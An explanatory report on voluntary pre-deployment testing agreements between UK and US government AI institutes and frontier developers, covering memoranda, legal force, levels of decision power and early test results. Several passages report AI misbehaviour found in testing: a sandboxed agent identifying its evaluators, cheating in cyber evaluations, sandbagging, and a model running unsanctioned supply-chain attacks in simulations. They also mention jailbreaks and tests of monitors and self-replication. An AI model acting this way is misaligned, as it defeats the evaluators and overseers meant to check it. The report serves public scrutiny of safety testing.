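# Pre-deployment testing agreements between government AI institutes and frontier AI developers since 2024

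## The testing institutes and what early access means

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. The tests cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, developed by companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a unit of the US Commerce Department have both carried out such tests since 2024. The US unit has had three names and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Developers give both bodies access under voluntary agreements. Evaluators sometimes start work after a restricted release to selected customers has begun, so "pre-deployment" means before the general public can use the model.

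Early access to a model does not by itself give an official authority over its release. An official can know a great deal about a model three weeks before the public does and still be unable to delay its release by even a day. For any given model, it therefore matters who could see it, who could delay or change its release, and on what authority.

### The UK institute

The British institute began as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government set up in April 2023. Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’* describes the taskforce as a government start-up meant to become the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and in September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November 2023, at the time of the first AI Safety Summit at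 Bletchley Park, the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute* overview states that the institute's founding mission was to "minimise surprise" from advances in AI. This mission involves gathering and sharing information, and it does not mention licensing or approval.

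Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State responsible, announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, he explained that the name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office.

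The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister reorganised the central departments. The Cabinet Office then took over responsibility for AI strategy and the institute (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

AISI says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024. It has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Some of the institute's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ.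 AISI describes itself as a research organisation and lists its functions as testing, research and informing policymakers.

### The US centre

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration established after its 2023 executive order on AI. It sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). The centre's third name, CAISSI, came from a September 2026 presidential order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with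 "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The new name was in use by 28 October (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

The centre's duties barely changed when it was last renamed. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and it assesses foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors. Congress had not put any of this into law by late June 2026, when a bill to do so had only just cleared a House committee, according to Roll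 Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The centre is much smaller than AISI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives its allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, puts the figure at about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the centre is spreading over two years. IFP also estimates that a technical employee costs the government roughly $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about forty people, with nothing left for computing or contractors. This is a rough ceiling, and it excludes staff on loan from other agencies.

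### How a pre-release test runs

Testing starts when a developer offers a model to an institute. The developer has usually signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intended cooperation that normally creates no legally enforceable duties. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the first American memoranda set up a framework for access to major new models before and after their public release. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides which version to hand over and when. Some of the models it hands over are not released soon, or at all. NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased.

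The two sides then arrange access. In the simplest case, the model stays on the company's servers and the evaluators send it requests over an interface, much as a paying customer would. The US agreements of 2026 also support testing in classified environments. When the model acts as an agent, running commands and using tools by itself, the evaluators need a sandbox, a closed computing environment that prevents it from doing damage outside. Good sandboxes are difficult to build. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent inside a sandbox on the institute's research platform had identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

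To test cyber capabilities, evaluators use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a flaw to reach hidden text, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks the model must break into over many steps. AISI built two ranges and ran seven models through them to measure how far each got in an extended attack.

In biology and chemistry, evaluators commonly ask a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. They want to measure uplift, which is the help a user gets beyond what they already know. A recent American example is DualChem, a set of 600 expert-written questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm, which Scale AI built in partnership with the US centre. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half of the questions correctly; the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. FedScoop reported that models often recognised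 that a question was open to misuse and answered it anyway. The developers kept the questions private because a model trained on them can score well without having the skill.

Autonomy tests measure whether a model could carry out AI research by itself, make copies of itself or evade attempts to control it. AISI has a self-replication benchmark called RepliBench and has tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

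Much of the work is interpreting the scores. IFP points out that a model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives it tools and memory and lets it work in steps, so evaluators have to experiment until they find the set-up that gets the best performance from it. They must also go through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Cheating further complicates interpretation, and in July 2026 AISI said it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

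The findings then go to the developer. In the United States, evaluators from across government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the US centre convenes. NIST describes the result as "voluntary product improvements", meaning that the company learns of a weakness and chooses what to do about it.

Testing does not always lead to a public report. AISI publishes reports on many of its evaluations. The US centre has stopped publishing its own, according to ABC News, and in June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) took up reports that superiors had told the centre to stop.

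### What changes the value of access

"Pre-deployment access" can mean anything from a weekend with a customer login to weeks of work on a model with its protections removed. The plainest difference is time. If a model completes a simulated attack in one attempt out of twenty, evaluators with time for only five independent attempts will see no success about 77 per cent of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). With sixty attempts, the chance of missing it falls to about 5 per cent. The limit on computation for each attempt matters in the same way. AISI found that raising this limit changes both an agent's measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Tests with little time or computation therefore tend to underestimate a model, because a success still shows that it has the ability but a failure may only mean that the evaluators ran out of time.

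The version an institute tests also matters, because developers keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release, and results from an early snapshot may not hold for the released product. Testing a near-final version gives a more accurate picture but leaves less time to act on it. An institute needs access to the model at least twice to get findings that are both accurate and early enough to be useful.

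Test results also depend on whether a model's safeguards are on. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals and classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. Tests with safeguards off measure what the model can do, and NIST says that developers frequently supply models in this state. Tests with safeguards on measure what an ordinary user or a determined attacker could get out of the product. Neither result can substitute for the other, because a model that refuses every dangerous request may still contain dangerous knowledge, and safeguards can be defeated. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests) even against the best-defended systems.

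Beyond a text interface, a developer might let evaluators retrain the model on their own data, inspect its internal computations or examine the company's safeguards. AISI's red team, which plays the attacker, has tested the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their models. Access to the model's reasoning, the text it writes for itself before answering, is a smaller but important concession. Without it, an evaluator who sees a wrong answer cannot easily tell whether the model lacked the ability, the question was flawed, or the model was sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. The written reasoning helps but is not conclusive, because it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

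An institute's right to publish its findings affects the developer more than the measurement itself does. An institute that can publish without the company's consent can warn customers, legislators and other governments, and the company has to consider that when it sets a release date. If the company can veto publication, the findings reach only the people it has already agreed to inform.

### Five levels of decision power

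Decision power here means what a government body can do about a release. It has five levels. In a hypothetical case that illustrates them, a developer called Arden plans to release a model on 1 June. In mid-May, a government institute finds that the model, with its safeguards off, can take control of a simulated power station.

1. Receive information. Arden lets the institute test the model and sends over its own results. The institute briefs ministers. Arden owes nobody a reply and releases the model on 1 June.
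2. Advise. The institute recommends a classifier that blocks questions about industrial control systems. Arden considers the advice, builds a weaker filter than the institute wanted, and releases on 1 June.
3. Delay. A clause in the agreement allows the institute to claim 21 more days of testing, and Arden must wait. On 22 June it may release the model unchanged.
4. Set conditions. The institute requires Arden to keep the model's cyber functions for customers whom it has vetted. Arden can release the model on those terms and on no others.
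5. Forbid. A minister orders Arden not to release the model. The order stands until the minister lifts it, whatever changes Arden offers.

Real cases are harder to classify, mostly because companies often do voluntarily what a stronger body could have made them do. If Arden is alarmed by the findings and postpones the release to July, the institute has still only advised. An institute counts as having the power to delay a release only if there is evidence that the company could not simply have refused. That power may come from a contract, a statute or an executive order, or from informal pressure, as when a government is a large customer and the company fears for its contracts. Informal pressure can move a release date as effectively as a legal order, but it is harder to document and can disappear when the minister changes.

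The levels do not always build on one another. A body could have the right to delay a release for three weeks but no right to ask for changes to the model. In practice, though, a body that can forbid a release can usually set conditions too, by offering to allow the release if the company agrees to them.

### What would make an arrangement a joint oversight committee

A joint oversight committee is a standing body in which government officials and company leaders jointly make decisions that bind the company. Regular contact between a company's engineers and a government's evaluators is far from enough to qualify. An arrangement would need six features to count as such a committee.

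The members must include named people from both sides who have the authority to commit their organisations; a company's liaison officer would not be enough. They must meet regularly, since a body that meets only in emergencies has no standing role in ordinary releases. They also need a defined remit, for example all models above a certain level of cyber capability, so that the company cannot choose case by case what they review.

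They also need a decision rule. If three officials and three executives must agree unanimously, the executives hold a veto and the officials can do little more than advise. If the officials have a casting vote, the committee can stop a release even if the executives object. The decision must also bind the company, so that it faces a legal or contractual consequence if it ignores the decision. Finally, the members must record what they decided and why, at least for a legislature or an auditor, because otherwise nobody outside can check whether the committee ever overruled anyone.

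NIST's AI consortium, founded in 2024 alongside the US AI Safety Institute, grew from about 200 partners to about 280 members. Its six task groups cover subjects such as testing, documentation, and chemical and biological security. NIST has not published any record of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium is meant to let companies and universities contribute to measurement standards, and it plays no part in deciding whether particular models are released.

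## How the UK institute gained access, 2023–2026

Nothing the government or the companies have published since 2023 obliges a developer to show the UK institute an unreleased model. The first public promise of access came before the institute existed. At London Tech Week in June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models for safety research, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). This wording did not guarantee access before release, since a tester can have priority over other outsiders and still receive a model after the public does.

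### What governments and companies said at Bletchley

The commitment that people usually cite is a chair's statement from 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, in which the UK as host recorded the conclusions of a leaders' session. The statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Their leaders "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to collaborate on testing the next generation of models.

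In the session's statement, governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". The statement says these tests should take place both before and after models are deployed, and that developers are responsible for devising and conducting their own safety tests. Participants also expressed a "shared ambition" to work together to put the session's outcomes into practice.

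The companies accepted the principle that governments should test frontier models both before and after release, but none committed to submitting any model. The statement has no notice period, no minimum test length and no provision for what should happen if a test goes badly. Governments said they would plan to share results with other countries where the model was going to be deployed, if they could do so safely.

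Officials described the outcome in stronger terms. A UK government press release presented the statement as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models are safe. Sunak announced that governments and AI companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released", as quoted in a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, went further six days later. He told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the companies had agreed to work with governments, before releasing their next models, "to do pre-deployment testing of those models for the most extreme risks" (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The published statement does not contain this promise by the companies.

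Outside accounts differed on how firm the agreement was. The law firm Pinsent Masons headlined its account *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* and wrote that government officials "will" examine the models. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* called the agreement "legally non-binding". UKTN (2023), a technology news site, reported on the day that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. It also reported that Labour, then in opposition, would make companies submit new models for independent safety tests before release if it won power.

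Clifford gave MPs more detail about access in practice than the statement contains. He told them that the body then becoming the AI Safety Institute already had agreements with companies on model access, which he could not describe in detail. One term he mentioned was "logging-free access", under which a company would not use the testers' inputs in any future version of its model. This protects the government, because a list of questions about building a weapon is itself sensitive. He also said that testers should at least receive the model in whatever form the public will get it. For a chatbot, a chat window would be enough. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), testers need to be able to do so too, and if the developer plans to give the whole model away, testers need the whole model.

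### The first tests and the complaints of 2024

Testing began within about three months. The institute's third progress report, which UK AISI dates to 5 February 2024, states that the institute had begun pre-deployment testing of advanced AI systems. That week the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources close to the companies, reported that the companies already wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relays the report, including the sources' point that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the tests.

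Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied on LinkedIn that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released" and that the institute was putting this into practice. He kept close to the wording of the Bletchley text and claimed nothing beyond it. A government spokesperson said that testing was under way, that the institute would share findings with developers "as appropriate", and that where it found risks, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching". The government had no means of enforcing this expectation.

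In the spring, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the institute before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had done so. The Center for AI Safety repeated the report and gave the example of Claude 3, which Anthropic had released as the most powerful language model then available to the public. In May, AISI said it had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed", as the Chancellor had announced in the Budget, and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies". These accounts can both be true, since AISI could have tested one model from one developer while other companies discussed terms without giving it access.

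In its *Third Report* (2024), published on 28 May, the House of Commons committee that had questioned Clifford asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested before deployment, what it had found, whether developers had made changes as a result, and whether any had declined to make a change. The committee also wanted a list of the models the institute had failed to get access to, with the names of any developers that had refused and their reasons. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* quotes the committee's view that a refusal would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley, whose terms nobody had published. Computer Weekly asked the department whether it had tested all the models that companies had agreed to provide, but got no answer.

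The government formally responded on 10 January 2025 (*1st Special Report*, 2025). By then the institute's access had improved. In November 2024 officials said that it had tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). That total does not separate models tested before release from those already on sale. At least two were tested before deployment, as shown by the joint evaluations that the institute and its US counterpart published of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

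The institute's access remained uneven even with the developer that had the best early record. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without details of its safety testing. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published a letter in which UK lawmakers, including the former Defence Secretary Des Browne, said that this "sets a dangerous precedent". The forum post *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* summarises reporting on the letter by TIME magazine, which established that Google DeepMind had not given the institute access before deployment. A company spokesperson replied that it had shared the model with the institute. Both statements can be true if the institute received the model after its release. The Bletchley text mentions testing both before and after deployment, which gave the company some defence for its answer.

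### The memoranda and the Microsoft partnership

Labour won the July 2024 election. It passed no law in the next year and a half to fulfil its promise on pre-release testing, but it signed voluntary memoranda with three developers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the government party to all of them.

Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first memorandum of understanding on 13 February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the agreement was new for the government but not exclusive, and that ministers hoped to strike similar deals with other companies. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) deals mostly with using AI in public services, and Anthropic announced it in those terms. Under the one paragraph that concerns the institute, DSIT and Anthropic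 will continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems "through Anthropic's partnership with AI Security Institute". Anthropic also offers data from its Economic Index, which records how people use its models. The memorandum does not mention early access or the publication of test results. It is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", and it has no end date.

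**OpenAI, 21 July 2025.** The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers adoption, data centres and, in its last section, technical information. It says that OpenAI and the government "will collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks", but only that this "may include" joint safety research and a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. OpenAI described the terms as "non-binding commitments to explore". The memorandum again omits early access, publication and an end date, and its clause on legal effect is the same as Anthropic's.

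**Google DeepMind, 11 December 2025.** The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the most specific of the three. In it, Google DeepMind promises to exchange more technical information with the institute, including signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and emerging security risks. In a sentence about joint research, the company also promises "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum does not say that this access will come before release, although the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro had made that gap obvious.

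The memorandum lasts for 36 months from the last signature, so it should lapse around the end of 2028. It is voluntary and not legally binding. It also states, in unusually careful language, that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind in competitions for government contracts. The company had reason to want that in writing, because the memorandum also says the company will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer.

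On the same day, the company and the institute announced a second memorandum between them, on research. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says that Google DeepMind has worked with the institute to test its most capable models since November 2023. It says the company will now also share "proprietary models, data and ideas" and publish joint reports with the institute. The research topics include ways to monitor a model's written reasoning and the effects of AI on the economy. UK AISI's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, also promises joint publications but mentions shared access only to "data and ideas". Neither announcement reproduces the memorandum.

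**Microsoft, 5 May 2026.** Public information about this agreement comes from two announcements. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes work on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on how conversational systems treat users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which also covers a US agreement, describes "collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models" but does not specify whether UK AISI will have access to them before release.

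ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft, Google and xAI had agreed to pre-deployment testing by both the US and UK institutes. The British announcement names only Microsoft, so ITPro probably conflated the UK partnership with the US agreements of the same month. UK AISI's list of posts, which runs to 26 October 2026, shows no similar partnership with Meta or xAI, although both took part in the Bletchley summit.

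In the table, "no clause" means the published memorandum has no term on the point. "Not public" means the parties left the term out of their announcements.

| Agreement | Early access | Information sharing | Publication of results | Legal effect | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government and Anthropic, February 2025 | No clause | Continued research with the institute; Economic Index data | No clause | Not legally binding | No clause |
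| UK government and OpenAI, July 2025 | No clause | Possible programme for technical information | No clause | Not legally binding | No clause |
| UK government and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access", with no reference to release | Capabilities, security risks, economic effects | No clause | Not legally binding | Lapses after 36 months |
| UK AISI and Google DeepMind, research, December 2025 | Models shared for research, according to the company; timing not public | Data and ideas | Joint publications; any right of veto not public | Not public | Not public |
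| UK AISI and Microsoft, May 2026 | Joint testing, according to the company; timing not public | Research on evaluation methods and safeguards | Microsoft says it will share what it learns; terms not public | Not public | Not public |

None of the three published memoranda has an exit clause. They hardly need one, because they are not legally binding and a party can stop cooperating at any time.

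The memoranda are a poor guide to what access the institute gets. In November 2025 UK AISI published alignment tests (tests of whether a model acts against its users' intentions) that included a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The memorandum with Anthropic has no early-access clause, so the working terms must be elsewhere, most likely in the access agreements that Clifford declined to describe or in their successors. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda both refer to an existing "partnership" with the institute but omit its terms. Those terms would determine how early a model arrives, in what version, and whether the company can hold back a report.

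### Why developers cooperate without a legal duty

Companies most readily cite the institute's expertise as their reason for giving it access. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that private companies cannot adequately test for some national security risks because they "do not have the knowledge of the most extreme cyber, bio and other threats". Microsoft made the same point two and a half years later, when it called this expertise "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. Much of it is restricted to people with security clearance, so a chemist at an AI company who knows a great deal about nerve agents may still be unable to judge whether a model's answer would help a real weapons programme. According to Information Age, the government said at the outset that the institute would draw on the "defence and national security community",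 whose help developers cannot hire.

Companies will wait only so long for this help. Clifford recalled that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, when it had no serious competitor. He expected much greater commercial pressure on the next version, since each month of testing delays sales. Three months after Bletchley, the Financial Times's sources asked the institute to hurry, which supported his prediction.

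Companies also have a reputational reason to grant access. A company that has passed a government test can say so, and Microsoft's announcement refers repeatedly to public trust and confidence. Refusal can draw criticism, as Google found with the lawmakers' letter. Its memorandum came a little over three months after the letter. The timing may be a coincidence, but by then Google knew that people were keeping track of which models the institute had seen.

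Companies may also cooperate in the hope of avoiding legislation. In February 2024 the government said that it would consider binding rules for developers of the most powerful systems, and that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced capabilities, as Computer Weekly reported. Labour had already promised to go further. A developer that refused access in those months would have given ministers a strong argument for legislation. This motive is inferred from the timing, and it weakens when legislation looks unlikely. A later MLex headline, *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*, would have reassured any company that was cooperating mainly for this reason.

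The memoranda also suggest a commercial motive. Each covers both security research and something the company wants to sell or build: Claude in public services, OpenAI's possible role in new data centres, and Gemini for government departments. All three state that they do not affect procurement. Even so, a company that hopes to work with a government in several areas has a reason to be helpful in each.

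### The risk in depending on goodwill

A tester who needs a company's permission to see its next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. Without falsifying any results, the tester might drop a line of questioning that the company finds intrusive, or describe a damaging result fully in a private briefing and more mildly in the public report. Outsiders would find either hard to detect because they never see the private version.

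The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, makes a related criticism in *Safety first?*. Many of the evaluators its researchers interviewed thought that current evaluation practices suited companies better than the public or regulators. The institute also argues that the voluntary system limits what testers can examine. Testers who don't know what data a developer trained a model on find it very hard to judge whether the model has unforeseen abilities, or whether the developer could have prevented them earlier. On this view, decisions about what to test and what access to give testers bias evaluations before any testing starts.

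AISI's officials explain the cooperation differently. They told Hersey that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute is "world leading". If companies come for the quality of the testing, a flattering report is of little use to them, since it would leave them unaware of a weakness that an attacker might find first. This argument is fair for private findings but weaker for public ones, where the company's interest can differ from the public's.

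The institute's publications are better evidence than its explanations for judging whether dependence on developers silences it. In May 2024 it reported that the safeguards of the models it had tested were "vulnerable to even basic" jailbreaks, but those models were already public, so it had not needed the developers' cooperation to test them. A more telling report came in September 2026, when the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. This is good evidence against the claim that dependence silences the institute, because the finding was plainly unwelcome to OpenAI, a partner with more models to come. It cannot rule out a subtler effect on what the institute chooses to test. The officials who called the institute world leading also told Hersey that legislation would make it easier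 to work with more companies, which concedes that voluntary cooperation had not brought in every company they wanted.

### Where the UK arrangements stand on the levels of decision power

AISI receives information and advises. The expectation the government spokesperson voiced in February 2024 belongs at the second level, as does companies' work with the institute on repairing their safeguards.

Nothing in the published texts indicates that the institute has the power to delay a release. When MPs asked whether any developer had declined to make a change, they assumed that developers could decline. An unpublished contract might give the institute more power, since all three memoranda allow for binding agreements. But a right to delay Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been of little use to the institute, which did not have the model before its release. Even the first level, receiving information, requires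 the developer's consent each time, and the institute cannot advise on a model that a company withholds.

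## The 2024 US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said a separate memorandum with each company would give the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The parties would also do joint research on how to evaluate models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The memoranda that the UK government signed with the same two companies in 2025 had no clause promising access before release.

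The US institute had test results for one of Anthropic's models before it had any agreement with the company. Before Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the UK institute tested it and shared the results with the US institute under an agreement between the two bodies, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

### What the companies promised

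NIST's announcement summarises the memoranda without reproducing them. It does not define a "major new model" or specify how many days of access the evaluators would get, which version they would receive, whether they could publish without the company's consent, or how either side could withdraw. The missing definition became relevant in October, when Anthropic upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet but kept the old name. A company that wanted to avoid a test could have argued that the model was not new, but Anthropic submitted it for testing.

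The announcement does not address legal force either. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called the memoranda "non-legally binding agreements". She contrasted them with SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier models that would have penalised companies for violations. The state senate approved the bill on the day of NIST's announcement. OpenAI had written to Californian lawmakers with concerns about the bill. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the federal agreement, saying it was "important that this happens at the national level". The voluntary federal agreement gave OpenAI an argument against compulsory state rules. The governor vetoed the bill a month later.

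Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said the US institute's expertise would help the company identify and reduce risks. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, hoped the work would offer "a framework that the rest of the world can build on", as quoted in Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds*. Both companies were among sixteen that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. According to FedScoop, the new agreements went further because they let the government examine the models.

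### The compulsory reporting duty

The memoranda were voluntary, but developers of the largest models were also required to report to the government under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order (Executive Office of the President, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023) invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose the reporting requirement within 90 days.

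The duty applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were models that could make it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, automate powerful cyber-attacks, or evade human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

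Companies had to report their current and planned training work and how they protected it from attack. They also had to disclose who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how they secured them. Finally, they had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done about the findings. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report the results of any testing they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

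Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting threshold for a model was 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that capacity, a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum.

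The reporting duty gave the government a legal right to information, and gave it earlier access than the memoranda did because it covered training that companies had planned but not begun. But it did not let officials test a model themselves or prevent a company from releasing a model the same day it reported an alarming result. Under the memoranda, officials could test a model, but only with the company's consent.

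The order also required the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board, with experts from industry, universities and government, to advise on AI in critical infrastructure. It gave the board no role in model releases.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. This ended the reporting duty, which a new president could remove without Congress because it rested on a presidential order. The voluntary memoranda remained in effect, and the US centre later renegotiated them.

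### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. The joint report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers four domains: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes compared the model with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, though not every test included all three. Each institute ran its own tests, and both helped to interpret the results. They had "a limited period of access" and did not publish its length. In that time, staff ran trial versions of the tests, read the transcripts, fixed faults in the prompts and software, and then ran the full set.

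Only the US institute published biology results. It used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks. The model did significantly worse than human experts on cloning procedures, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well on tables of data. It slightly outperformed the experts on DNA and protein sequences once the evaluators gave it programming tools for handling them. The questions tested ordinary research skills, and the evaluators noted that they had not tested the model's knowledge of biological weapons.

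For cybersecurity, the US institute used Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional-level competitions, and gave each model ten attempts at each challenge. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 challenges (32.5 per cent) at least once, and the best comparison model solved 14 (35 per cent). The institutes expressed uncertainty as a standard error, the standard deviation of the scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For 13 successes in 40, the standard error is about 7.4 percentage points, so a gap of one challenge is too small to show which model was better. The evaluators would have needed about 2,200 challenges to reduce the standard error to one point.

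The UK institute ran 47 challenges, 32 of them private. The upgraded Sonnet solved 90 per cent of those that experts had rated as suitable for a technical person without security training, and the June version solved 82 per cent. Of the 14 challenges at the next level, which corresponds to one to three years of professional experience, the upgraded version solved 36 per cent and the June version 29 per cent, a difference of one challenge.

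Human testers then tried to find out how much help the model needed on tasks it had failed. On one, it repeatedly found two of the three weaknesses in a system but could not exploit the third, a cryptographic flaw, even with hints. On another, testers gave it the correct strategy and part of the code, and it still could not write a working attack. These trials are more informative than the percentages because they show that in both cases the model could recognise a weakness but not exploit it.

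The US software tests came from MLAgentBench, in which a model must improve another machine-learning system. Scores are scaled so that a simple baseline is 0 per cent and the best human result is 100 per cent. Over nine tasks, the upgraded Sonnet averaged 57.3 per cent (standard error 7.3 points) and the June version averaged 46.2 per cent (standard error 5.3 points). The evaluators found no statistically significant improvement. Their summary gives the June score as 48 per cent, which does not match their table.

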